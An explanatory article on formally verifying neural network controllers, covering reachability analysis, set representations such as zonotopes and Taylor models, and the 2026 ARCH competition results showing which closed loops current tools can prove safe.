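# The scale gap between neural controllers that can be formally verified and those that run on real hardware

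## What does it mean to verify a neural controller?

A neural controller is a neural network that operates a machine. It takes in measurements, such as positions, speeds or currents, and sends commands to motors, valves or coils, often many times a second. Engineers usually train the network, either by reinforcement learning, where it improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, or by having it imitate an existing controller. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, so engineers can't check the controller by reading them. In formal verification, a software tool takes the network, a model of the machine and a requirement, and tries to prove mathematically that the machine will meet the requirement from every starting condition in a given range.

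Current tools can verify small neural networks that control machines with short equations of motion, over short periods of operation. Learned controllers on demanding hardware, such as the one that shaped plasmas in the TCV tokamak, a fusion experiment in Lausanne, are beyond what these tools can verify. How far beyond depends on what a proof has to cover.

### A pole on a cart

The inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a cart that rolls along a rail, is a common teaching example in control. The pole falls unless a controller moves the cart to keep it upright, much as a person balances a broom on an open palm. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that is one of twelve test problems in a yearly competition for verification tools.

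Four numbers fix how this system will move from any moment on: the cart's position x₁, its velocity x₂, the pole's angle from upright x₃, and the rate x₄ at which that angle changes. Together they are the **state**. The cart and pole, or the equations that stand in for them, are the **plant**. The network that sets the cart's acceleration is the **policy**. With a prime for "rate of change" and u for the network's output, the equations are

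x₁' = x₂

x₂' = 2u

x₃' = x₄

x₄' = (m·l·(g·sin x₃ − 2u·cos x₃) − μ·x₄) / I

where m and l are the pole's mass and length, I its moment of inertia, μ the friction at the hinge and g gravity. The term with sin x₃ makes the pole fall, faster the further it leans. The term with u is the policy's only means of pushing back.

Any plant of this kind fits the general form

x'(t) = f(x(t), u), with u = N(x(kδ)) for t between kδ and (k+1)δ.

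Here f is the plant's law of motion and N is the network. The policy reads the state at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, computes a command, and holds it until the next reading. Each cycle is a **control step**. For the cart, δ is 0.02 seconds, or fifty steps a second. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model for neural controllers in general, but adds stages before and after the network that convert sensor data and keep commands within the motors' range.

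The policy and plant form a **closed loop**, in which each command changes the state and the new state determines the next command. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) separates two verification tasks. Open-loop verification checks the network's outputs for a given set of inputs, without the plant. It can prove, for example, that the network never outputs a command above a certain acceleration. Closed-loop verification checks whether the pole stays up. A slightly wrong command does no harm once, but the same error at five hundred consecutive steps can bring the pole down, so the closed-loop proof has to follow the effects of every command through the plant and back into the network.

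### Samples, probabilities and proofs

Simulating a controller for ten seconds from each of a thousand starting states shows only how it behaves from those states, out of infinitely many. Wang and colleagues point out that this kind of sampling cannot support a statement such as "no trajectory from the initial set hits an obstacle". Hardware trials have the same limit but, unlike any computation, they test the controller on the real plant.

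A failed run is stronger evidence than a successful one, because a single failure refutes a claim about all starting states. Deliberately searching for failures is called falsification, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) stress in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that a search that finds none guarantees nothing. Even a failure in simulation needs checking, because simulators approximate. CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, recomputes a failing run with guaranteed error bounds before counting it as a refutation.

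Statistical guarantees get more out of the same runs. The tester draws starting states at random and independently from a stated distribution, and derives a bound on the probability V that a fresh run will fail. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare several ways to obtain such bounds, all of the form

P(V > ε) ≤ β.

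This approach uses two probabilities. The accuracy ε limits how often a new run fails, while the confidence parameter β limits the chance that the bound on V is wrong because the sampled runs happened to be too mild. In the simplest method, the tester fixes the policy, runs M new trials and counts failures. If there are none, the formula reduces to ε = 1 − β^(1/M). With β = 0.001, a thousand clean runs of the cart give a failure probability of at most about 0.7%, and ten thousand lower that limit to about 0.07%.

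That formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of states, and the tester needs no equations for the plant, only the ability to run it. This explains much of the appeal. But the bound allows failures, which could all lie in one corner of the starting range. It also holds only for the distribution the tester chose. If the machine in service starts in that corner more often than the random draws did, the 0.7% no longer applies.

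More refined methods, such as conformal prediction, share these limits. This method widens a predicted region until it covers a chosen share of fresh data, but *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that the resulting region need not be close to the full set of states the system can reach. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies the technique to a learned policy and a learned model of its plant to check that the system is likely to stay within a safe region for a set number of steps, at a confidence level chosen in advance.

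A formal proof covers every starting state in the range, including those that random sampling would almost never hit. Manganaris and colleagues put all the verification methods they survey into one form: for all initial states in some set, the policy acting in its environment produces only trajectories that satisfy the specification. Since no tool can check infinitely many states one by one, a widely used family of tools computes with whole sets. These tools start from the full range of initial states and compute an **over-approximation** of the states the closed loop can reach, which is a set that contains all of them and usually others. They don't compute the exact set because that problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every system. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe.

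### Specifications and verdicts

A proof needs three things fixed in advance. The **specification** is the property to prove. Here, the cart must stay within 0.001 (about a millimetre) of the middle of the rail from the eighth to the tenth second, with the pole's angle and angular velocity also within 0.001 of zero. The **initial set** is the range of starting states. The cart may start up to 10 cm from the middle and the pole up to 0.1 radians (nearly six degrees) from upright, with small limits on both velocities. The **horizon** is the length of time the proof covers, in this case ten seconds or 500 control steps, and the proof alone guarantees nothing after that.

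Other specifications define a region that the system must avoid or reach. In one competition problem, a car with a learned cruise control must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. In another, a robot must avoid an obstacle throughout and be in a goal region at the sixth second.

A verification tool is **sound** if every property that it reports as true is true. It is **complete** if it reports every true property as true. These are the definitions of Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A tool that over-approximates can be sound without being complete, and for that reason there are three possible verdicts:

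- *Verified*: the computed set satisfies the specification, so every true trajectory does.
- *Falsified*: the tool has found a starting state from which the loop violates the specification.
- *Unknown*: the tool has found neither a proof nor a violation.

An "unknown" result leaves open whether the controller is safe. It often means that the over-approximation grew until it overlapped the forbidden region, which can happen because the controller is dangerous or because the computed set is too loose. In the competition, the tool JuliaReach returned "unknown" for a small four-rotor drone that must climb to a given height and stay there. CORA and a third tool, CROWN-Reach, proved the same specification for the same network, so JuliaReach's result reflected its precision and not a fault in the controller. JuliaReach could also prove the specification once its users had shrunk the initial set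 to a hundredth of its width in each of the six dimensions in which it extends.

### What a proof is conditional on

Every verdict of "verified" holds only under certain conditions, and those conditions can account for most of the gap between a proof and a working machine.

A proof depends first on the plant model. The cart equations above leave out friction in the wheels, bending of the pole and noise in the sensors. A proof about them applies to a real cart only to the extent that these effects are negligible or the model includes them as bounded disturbances. The competition's airplane model is even less realistic. It sets mass, moments of inertia and gravity to 1, and treats the aerodynamic forces as part of the forces that the controller commands. Manganaris and colleagues consider the need for highly accurate, deterministic models a basic limit of set-based methods, which have succeeded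 mostly in small simulated settings.

The model being verified also includes the controller's timing. The tool immrax assumes that the network responds continuously, rather than holding each command until the next step. This assumption reverses the result on a plain pendulum. Three tools verify the controller when it updates every 0.05 seconds, but immrax finds a violation when the same network responds continuously.

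A verdict also depends on how strict the specification is. The competition includes two controllers for a double pendulum, labelled "less robust" and "more robust". Tools verified the less robust one and falsified the more robust one, but these verdicts do not rank the controllers because each had to meet a different specification. The "more robust" controller had to keep all four state variables between −1.5 and 1.5, while the "less robust" one had to keep them between −1.7 and 2, though for longer.

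A verification result can depend heavily on the initial set. CORA verified the cart's specification, but for an initial set cut to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume (0.4⁴).

The last condition is the arithmetic. Most proofs treat the network as a function over the real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 if the addition is done first and 1 if the subtraction is done first. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network but unsound for the one that runs on the computer. They exploit this difference by building networks that misbehave only under particular hardware or software conditions. They planted these faults deliberately, and in classifiers rather than controllers,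 so the experiment shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they would occur in a normally trained controller. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) claims more broadly that rounding discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs, and proposes verifying the program code itself.

### Four dimensions of the gap

The distance between controllers that tools can verify and controllers that run real machines has at least four dimensions.

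1. **Network size**, in neurons or in trained weights. No network in the 2026 competition has more than a thousand neurons.
2. **Inputs and states.** The inputs are what the policy reads; the states are what the proof must track. The two counts can differ, since a policy may see only part of the state or only measurements that depend on it.
3. **Control steps.** What matters is the number of decisions within the horizon, so ten seconds at fifty steps a second is a longer problem than ten seconds at five.
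4. **The plant model**: whether the plant has a short set of equations, exists only as a large simulation program, or is known only through recorded data.

The competition results suggest that these can't be combined into one figure for how many times too large real controllers are. Network size is a poor guide to how hard a controller is to verify, even for the same robot. Two of the competition's networks steer the same robot and have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. CORA verified one in 2.3 seconds and needed 411.6 seconds for the other. The difference came from training, as the faster one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

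The number of states alone is also a poor guide to how hard a controller is to verify. CORA took 33 seconds for the twelve-state drone with its full initial set, but 227 seconds for the four-state cart with its reduced one. Sasaki and colleagues suspect the cart took longer because of its rapid control steps, since each pass through the network and plant can add to the over-approximation. The specification can also make verification difficult. A spacecraft docking problem with four states, linear dynamics and a simple network has stayed unsolved for another year, which they attribute to its nonlinear specification. The spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance, and both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squared states.

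The dimensions also trade off against one another. A team can often make a failed proof succeed by shortening the horizon or narrowing the initial set. The largest network ever verified and the longest horizon ever verified may therefore come from different problems, and a controller that needs both may be out of reach even if each is achievable separately. The plant model, by contrast, can't be placed on a numerical scale. A tool that works on equations can't be applied when the plant is a simulation program or a table of measurements, however small the network and however few the steps.

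## How do tools compute everything a controlled system can do?

When equations describe the plant, a tool can propagate the whole initial set through the closed loop, one control step at a time, and compare the result with the specification. Engineers call this reachability analysis. Its main difficulty is that each step usually enlarges the computed set a little, and the next step starts from the enlarged set.

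### One cycle of the calculation

Let Φ be everything that the policy and the plant do in one control step of length δ. If R(k) is the set of states the loop can be in after k steps, then R(k+1) = Φ(R(k)). Tools work instead with over-approximations S(k), which contain R(k). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, points out that these must also be efficient to compute. A cycle has four stages.

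1. The tool takes S(k), an enclosure of the current states. At the start this is the initial set.
2. It computes a set of commands that includes every output the network can produce for states in S(k).
3. It solves the plant equations for all these states and commands together, over the period δ. A specification such as "never touch the obstacle" also applies between two readings, so the tool has to enclose the states during the period as well as at its end.
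4. It compares the result with the specification, and uses the states at the end of the period as S(k+1) for the next cycle.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows by induction that this is sound. If S(k) contains R(k), then Φ(S(k)) contains Φ(R(k)), because adding starting states can't remove any results. The tool makes S(k+1) contain Φ(S(k)), so S(k+1) also contains R(k+1). The argument doesn't limit how much larger S(k+1) can be than Φ(S(k)).

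The second stage is difficult because of the network's activation functions. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, which is easy to do with sets, and then applies a nonlinear activation function to each neuron. The common ReLU function, max(0, z), passes positive inputs through and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input is positive for every state in the set, or negative for every state, the function is linear over that set and the tool can apply it without losing accuracy. If the input can have either sign, the tool must either treat the two cases separately or approximate. Kochdumper and colleagues note that treating all cases separately can produce 2ᵛ sets for a network of v neurons. For the robot controllers with two layers of 64 neurons, that could mean about 3 × 10³⁸ sets, so most tools approximate.

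### A two-neuron controller

A system with a single state is enough to show what can go wrong. Take the plant

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k).

Without control, x grows by 20% per step. The policy is a network with two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), u = −0.7h₁ + 0.7h₂.

Only h₁ is active when x is positive and only h₂ is active when x is negative, and in both cases u = −0.7x. The closed loop is therefore x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), so the state halves at every step.

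Suppose x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, and a tool bounds the network and the plant separately with intervals. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.7 and 0.7, which is the exact range of the policy's commands. In the plant equation, 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2. Adding the two ranges gives −1.9 to 1.9, but the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. Each step multiplies the computed range by 1.9, so after ten steps it is about 613 times its original size, while the true range has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original size.

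The sum is wrong because it allows x = 1 together with u = 0.7, whereas the policy's command at x = 1 is −0.7. Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a quantity in a calculation as an independent number, which is called the **dependency problem**. Subtracting x from itself, for x between 0 and 1, gives the interval from −1 to 1 instead of zero. The problem arises at every step of feedback control because the current state affects the next one both directly, through the plant, and indirectly, through the command. The command is meant to counteract the plant, and the interval calculation loses that counteraction. Stronger feedback widens the bound further. A policy u = −1.2x would bring the state to zero in one step, but the interval bound would grow by a factor of 2.4.

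If the tool keeps u as the expression −0.7x and substitutes it into the plant equation, it gets 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, which removes the error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) builds a verification method on this idea, using linear expressions in shared symbols for the network and the plant.

The tool still has to derive the expression from the network, which is simple when the sign of x is known. When x can lie on either side of zero, each neuron has a kink inside the range. A common approximation replaces max(0, x) on the interval from −1 to 1 with the line 0.5x + 0.25, which is off by at most 0.25 in either direction. Using such lines for both neurons gives u = −0.7x with an error of at most 0.35, so the next state lies between −0.85 and 0.85. Kochdumper and colleagues also give a quadratic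 approximation of ReLU, which halves the error here and narrows the next state's range to ±0.675. Splitting the initial set at x = 0 removes the error, because neither half has the kink inside it.

| Method | Growth factor per step | Largest x after ten steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for network and plant | 1.9 | 613 |
| u linked to x, each neuron approximated by a line | 0.85 | 0.20 |
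| u linked to x, each neuron approximated by a quadratic | 0.675 | 0.020 |
| u linked to x, initial set split at zero | 0.5 | 0.00098 |

If the specification were that x must never exceed 2 in size, separate intervals would return "unknown" at the second step. Any of the other three methods would prove the specification for any number of steps the user requested.

### What each kind of set keeps

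The way a tool stores its sets determines how much of the link between x and u it keeps. An interval box stores only a lower and an upper limit for each state. It is fast to compute with, but it doesn't record how states relate to each other or to commands.

Boxes have another weakness, which appears only with two or more states. Suppose a plant rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin in each step. A square of starting states becomes a square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the original. In the next step, the tool rotates this larger box and encloses it in a still larger one. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This growth from repeatedly enclosing a set in a shape that doesn't fit it is called the **wrapping effect**. It occurs here without a neural network, so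 better bounds on the network can't prevent it.

A zonotope avoids the problem for linear systems. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, define it by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, g₂, …, called generators. The set consists of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, with each β between −1 and 1.

To rotate or stretch a zonotope, a tool only has to rotate or stretch its centre and generators, so the tilted square needs no box around it. States and commands can share the same β, which lets a zonotope keep linear links such as u = −0.7x. It cannot capture curvature, because every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre. Each approximated neuron also adds a generator to account for its error, and the list grows until the tool merges some generators into a simpler shape, which brings back some wrapping.

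Polynomial zonotopes allow powers and products of the factors. The points (α, α²), for α between −1 and 1, form an arc that a polynomial zonotope represents exactly, while an ordinary zonotope has to cover it with a parallelogram or something larger. Polynomial operations on these sets are exact, so when a tool replaces a neuron with a quadratic, the only new error is the difference between the two. However, Kochdumper and colleagues warn that the representation grows with each layer and recommend reducing it repeatedly in deep networks.

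A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. In reachability analysis, the polynomial usually expresses the current state in terms of the initial state, so a tool can trace which starting states lead to which results. The polynomial preserves dependencies, but the remainder loses them, as a box does. A Taylor model therefore works well as long as the remainder stays small.

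### How four tools combine them

The four tools in the 2026 competition make different choices for the network and the plant. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes to represent sets for both. It goes through the network layer by layer, finds limits for each neuron's input, fits a quadratic between those limits, and adds the fitting error to the set. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA can also refine its neuron approximations automatically when the result is too loose.

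JuliaReach computes the plant's motion with Taylor models and the network's output with zonotopes. Each method suits its task, but the tool has to convert the set of possible states from a Taylor model to a zonotope before passing it through the network, then convert the network's output back to a Taylor model.

CROWN-Reach also uses Taylor models for the plant, and pairs them with a method called CROWN for the network. CROWN finds two linear functions of the input, one always below the network's output and one always above it. It works backward from the output. For the two-neuron policy, it would start with u = −0.7h₁ + 0.7h₂, replace h₁ and h₂ with linear bounds in x, and add up the coefficients of x before computing any range. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), which describes a similar pairing, explains that linear Taylor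 models pushed forward through a network approximate each layer independently and accumulate errors, while the backward method accounts for what later layers do with each neuron. The pairing in that paper requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so that they differ only by a constant and can be turned back into a Taylor model. CROWN-Reach runs the network calculation on graphics processors, where it can handle very large networks, but computes its Taylor models on ordinary processors.

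The tool immrax uses the simplest sets, mainly boxes. For a plant with n states, it constructs a system with 2n states, one for each lower and upper limit, and simulates that system once. The resulting trajectory bounds every trajectory of the original loop. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) describes how to keep these boxes from growing as fast as in the two-neuron example. To find how quickly a state's lower limit can fall, the method considers only the face of the box where that state equals its lower limit. CROWN's linear bounds then let the calculation account for some of the command's dependence on the state. For the competition, immrax's developers also used a newer method that propagates more general flat-sided shapes.

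immrax also differs in assuming continuous feedback. That assumption reversed the verdict on the pendulum, and a simpler plant shows how much continuous and held commands can differ. For the plant x' = u with the policy u = −50x, continuous feedback makes x decay rapidly to zero. If the policy instead acts every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between, each step changes x to x − 0.05 × 50x = −1.5x, so its magnitude grows without limit. A proof for the continuous loop would be correct but would give no assurance about a digital controller running at that rate. The two loops behave similarly when the control steps are short enough, but a tool has to bound the difference before a proof for one can count as a proof for the other.

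### The price of smaller pieces

When a computed set is too large, a tool can split the initial set into smaller pieces, run the calculation on each, and combine the results. This helps because a curved function is closer to a straight line over a short range. To prove the whole set safe, the tool must prove every piece safe.

Splitting takes few pieces when it removes a specific obstacle, but many when it has to make up for lost dependencies. In the two-neuron example, one cut at zero makes the linked calculation exact at every step. With separate intervals, each piece still grows by a factor of 1.9 per step, so the tool would need about 613 pieces for each to be no wider than the original set after ten steps.

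The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Cutting each of n dimensions into k parts gives kⁿ boxes, so ten parts per dimension gives 10,000 boxes for the cart's four dimensions and a trillion for twelve. Covering the four-rotor drone's original initial set with boxes the size of the one JuliaReach could verify would also take a trillion (100⁶). Larger boxes may work in parts of the set, but even a tiny fraction of a trillion runs would take a great deal of computing.

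Tools therefore try to split only where splitting helps. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) starts from a quick bound based on how steeply the network's output can change, and keeps dividing the input set until the error is below a chosen level. With this type of bound, halving the radius of a piece halves the allowance for error. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) approximates the whole network by one quadratic, instead of neuron by neuron, and limits the remaining error by a term proportional to the cube of the radius, so halving the radius reduces that term to an eighth. The method needs a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Better bounds of this kind reduce the number of cuts, but they don't change how the number of boxes grows with the dimension.

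CROWN-Reach splits the set of states too, and processes many pieces in parallel. Verifiers for networks outside a control loop also split on individual neurons, which helps them verify much larger networks.

### Meeting in the middle

The calculation can also run backward, from the goal or the unsafe region towards the initial set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the two directions. Its method runs forward from the initial set for most of the horizon and backward from the end for the remaining steps, then compares the sets where they meet.

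The backward set depends on the type of specification. To prove that the system avoids a region, the method computes a set that contains every state that might lead there, and possibly some that cannot. The forward set must not touch this set. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the method computes a set that contains only states certain to get there despite disturbances, though it may omit some of them. The forward set must lie entirely inside this set.

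Akinwande and colleagues solve each step as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, for example to record whether a ReLU neuron is active. A "concrete" step encloses its result in a box before the next step, which causes wrapping. A "symbolic" calculation treats several steps as one larger problem and draws a box only at the end. This is more accurate, but the problem grows with each step included. Their fifty-step proof for a simple car uses four forward blocks of ten steps, one forward block of seven, and three backward steps. They keep the backward part short because a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one.

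They tested the method on three of the competition's plants, each with policies of half, equal and double the number of neurons in the competition's controller. The comparison was with an earlier forward method, in seconds of computing time:

| Plant and policy | Forward only | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding the unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA), large | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
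| Car, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 |
| Car, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

For the large car policy, each FABRIC proof is more than seven times faster than the forward method. This overstates the gain somewhat, because one forward run answers both questions, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. With FABRIC's two times added together, the speed-up is 2.2 to 3.7 times across the three car policies. On the easy TORA problem FABRIC is slower, and for the six-state aircraft its two proofs together take about twice as long as the forward method. So the gain does not simply increase with difficulty or with the number of states. The proofs also treat the plant as moving in discrete steps, so they do not cover its motion between readings.

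### Fitting the whole set instead of its centre

Another improvement is to the polynomials themselves. A Taylor expansion matches a function and its derivatives at one point, usually the centre of the set, and is extremely accurate nearby. Xie and Alanwar show that for some common activation functions it fails completely on wide sets. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 for real z but becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±iπ, so its Taylor series centred at zero converges only within a distance of π, about 3.14. On the interval from −4 to 4, the error reaches 0.82 for a Taylor polynomial of degree 4 and 700 for one of degree 32.

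Chebyshev interpolation fits the polynomial at points spread over the entire interval. For the same function, its largest error is 0.031 at degree 4 and less than a billionth at degree 32. Xie and Alanwar used it in a polynomial-zonotope method and left the rest unchanged, so that any difference in the results comes from the choice of polynomial.

On TORA, a four-state cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, the Taylor and Chebyshev versions both proved the published specification from the published initial set, and their computed sets agreed to eight significant digits. They differed when Xie and Alanwar widened the initial set. With a sigmoid controller, the Taylor version kept its sets bounded over all ten control steps up to 76.2 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version up to 102.2 times. With a tanh controller, the figures were 108 and 181. The calculation breaks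 down beyond these widths, but keeping the sets bounded is a weaker test than meeting the original specification. When Xie and Alanwar required the state to stay within limits close to the published ones, the two versions tied because the system's actual motion used up the available margin.

Two other examples did change from "unknown" to proven over 100 steps, though neither contains a neural network. The two versions give identical results when the plant is polynomial, and the measured ratio was exactly 1 on a competition controller with ReLU neurons. In the first runs, the closed-loop walls were 33 to 38% further out. This gain fell to 9 to 22% after Xie and Alanwar gave the Taylor version tighter error bounds, which suggests that part of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline.

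At higher degrees, the sets computed by both versions exploded once they reached a width of about 1, even though the true sets stayed small and eventually shrank to a point. Xie and Alanwar traced this to the box that their method draws around the set at every step. They propose passing on a rotated frame instead of an upright box, but leave this to future work.

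## What are the largest control loops that tools verify today?

In the July 2026 round of the ARCH competition, the verified loop with the most states was a simulated four-rotor drone, which has 12 states. Its policy has 192 neurons, and the proof covers 50 control steps, or five seconds of flight. Tools also verified policies with more neurons and one loop with more control steps, but only for plants with four states.

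The four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. Sasaki and colleagues describe the competition as a survey of what tools can do, not a ranking. The computing times support only rough comparisons because the tools use different programming languages and most teams adjusted their settings for each problem. The server's specification also lists no graphics processor, though CROWN-Reach and immrax could use one to run faster.

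### The twelve problems

Some problems come with more than one controller. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses nine of the same problems in its own tests and gives the layer widths for the airplane, the single pendulum and the ReLU controller of TORA (the cart with a rotating weight). The number of control steps is the horizon divided by the control period.

| Problem | States | Hidden layers × neurons | Control period | Horizon | Control steps |
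|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 3 × 100 | 1 s | 20 s | 20 |
| TORA, sigmoid and tanh | 4 | 3 × 20 | 0.5 s | 5 s | 10 |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 4 | 1 × 500 | 0.2 s | 10 s | 50 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | nine networks, each 5 × 20 | 1 s | 10 s | 10 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 0.05 s | 1 s | 20 |
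| Double pendulum, less robust | 4 | not stated | 0.05 s | 1 s | 20 |
| Double pendulum, more robust | 4 | not stated | 0.02 s | 0.4 s | 20 |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 | 0.1 s | 2 s | 20 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 0.1 s | 3 s | 30 |
| Four-rotor drone | 12 | 3 × 64 | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 1 s | 40 s | 40 |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 0.2 s | 6 s | 30 |
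| Cart and pole | 4 | not stated | 0.02 s | 10 s | 500 |

Sasaki and colleagues report that the collection has at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers per architecture, and at most 12 inputs and 6 outputs, both for the airplane. The collision-avoidance networks have nine outputs, but these are scores for nine possible advisories, and the plant receives only the highest-scoring one.

Networks with similar numbers of neurons can have very different numbers of trained weights. The car's network has 500 neurons in one layer, and about 3,500 weights and biases. The docking network has 512 neurons split evenly between two layers, and about 67,600 weights and biases, because each neuron in the second layer takes input from all 256 in the first. No tool has verified the docking network from its full initial set. Among networks with published widths, TORA's ReLU controller, with about 20,800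 weights and biases, is the largest by this count that a tool has verified from a full initial set.

### The verdicts

In the next table, ✓ means verified, ✗ falsified and ? unknown. The numbers are computing times in seconds, and a dash means the tool's results contain no entry.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | ✓ 3.2 | ✓ 2.9 | ✓ 0.12 | ✓ 0.49 |
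| TORA, ReLU | ✓ 9.0 | ✓ 2.9 | – | ✓ 65.6 |
| TORA, sigmoid | ✓ 4.7 | ✓ 7.1 | ✓ 0.04 | ✓ 0.15 |
| TORA, tanh | ✓ 2.4 | ✓ 5.9 | ✓ 0.04 | ✓ 0.12 |
| Unicycle | ✓ 8.0 | ✓ 10.5 | – | ✓ 7.1 |
| Collision avoidance | 3 ✓, 5 ✗, each under 0.3 | 3 ✓, 5 ✗, each under 0.4 | – | 2 ✓, 2 ✗, each under 0.03 |
| Single pendulum | ✓ 4.1 | ✓ 0.65 | ✗ 0.03 | ✓ 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | ? 5.6 | ✓ 67.3 | – | ✓ 824.7 |
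| Double pendulum, more robust | ✗ 5.6 | ✗ 1.2 | – | ✗ 0.39 |
| Airplane | ✗ 6.8 | ✗ 6.1 | – | ✗ 1.9 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | ✓ 5.2 | ✓ 3.2 | ✗ 0.92 (disputed) | ✓ 7.2 |
| Four-rotor drone | ✓ 33.4 | ✓ 3,465.8 | – | ? 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | ? 95.0 | – | – | ? 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard training | ✓ 411.6 | ✓ 134.9 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust training | ✓ 2.3 | ✓ 22.5 | ✓ 32.6 | ✓ 7.6 |
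| Cart and pole | ✓ 227.2 (smaller initial set) | ? 6.5 | – | – |

CROWN-Reach's "unknown" for the cart is inferred from an original entry named "Balancing", which matches no other problem. JuliaReach's times for the drone and the spacecraft probably don't measure the failed attempts, because they match the times that Sasaki and colleagues give for successful runs on smaller initial sets.

On eight of the twelve problems, at least one tool verified at least one controller from the full initial set. Of the other four, every tool that tried the airplane problem falsified it, and CORA verified the cart only from a smaller initial set. Docking remains open, and the results for collision avoidance are mixed.

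In the collision-avoidance problem, the networks advise a pilot once a second, and the pilot can choose among several accelerations that comply with the advice. The specification requires the aircraft to stay clear of the other one whatever the pilot chooses. None of the tools checked this in full. In each run, the pilot always picked the middle acceleration or, in separate runs by CORA and CROWN-Reach, always the one that brings the aircraft closer together. A proof for one fixed choice doesn't automatically cover a pilot who varies. For two of the four starting climb rates, however, all three tools used on the problem found a near-collision even with middle accelerations, which is enough to show that the specification is violated.

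Sasaki and colleagues report contradictory results for immrax on the attitude-control problem, marking the specification as falsified in their table but writing in the text that immrax verified it. Their closing discussion supports the table, because it lists this problem among those where immrax's assumption of continuous feedback changes the outcome. They also describe the aim of the problem as showing that the specification does *not* hold, although the other three tools verified that it does.

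### Where the tools reach their limits

The tools' results differ most on the drone. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes and needed 58 minutes, about a hundred times as long as CORA. JuliaReach found a proof only for a much smaller initial set. This spread suggests that twelve states and 50 steps are near the limit of current tools, since all of them handle easier loops, such as the cruise control, in a few seconds at most.

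CORA loses its lead on the less robust double pendulum, which has only four states and 20 steps. It returned "unknown", while CROWN-Reach found a proof with 225 boxes and JuliaReach with 72. Two hinged links that start 57 to 74 degrees from upright follow strongly nonlinear equations, so a tool that handles the drone can still fail on a short problem with few states.

The cart-and-pole problem has ten times as many control steps as any other. In CORA's reduced initial set, the cart starts within 4 cm of the middle of the rail and the pole within 2.3 degrees of upright.

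In spacecraft docking, the nonlinear specification is probably not the only obstacle, because the safety margin is also very small. The spacecraft must keep its speed below

0.2 + 2 × 0.001027 × distance,

in metres and seconds. At the nearest corner of the initial set, the distance is 99 m, so the limit is 0.403 m/s. The fastest starting speed is 0.28 m/s in both directions at once, or 0.396 m/s. The spacecraft can therefore start less than 2% below its limit, and a computed set that is even slightly too large will cross it. JuliaReach proved the specification in seven seconds once its users had halved the range of starting velocities, which lowers the top speed to 0.198 m/s and leaves a margin of about half the limit. CORA had a more basic problem: its computed set exploded over the 40 seconds although simulated trajectories looked stable.

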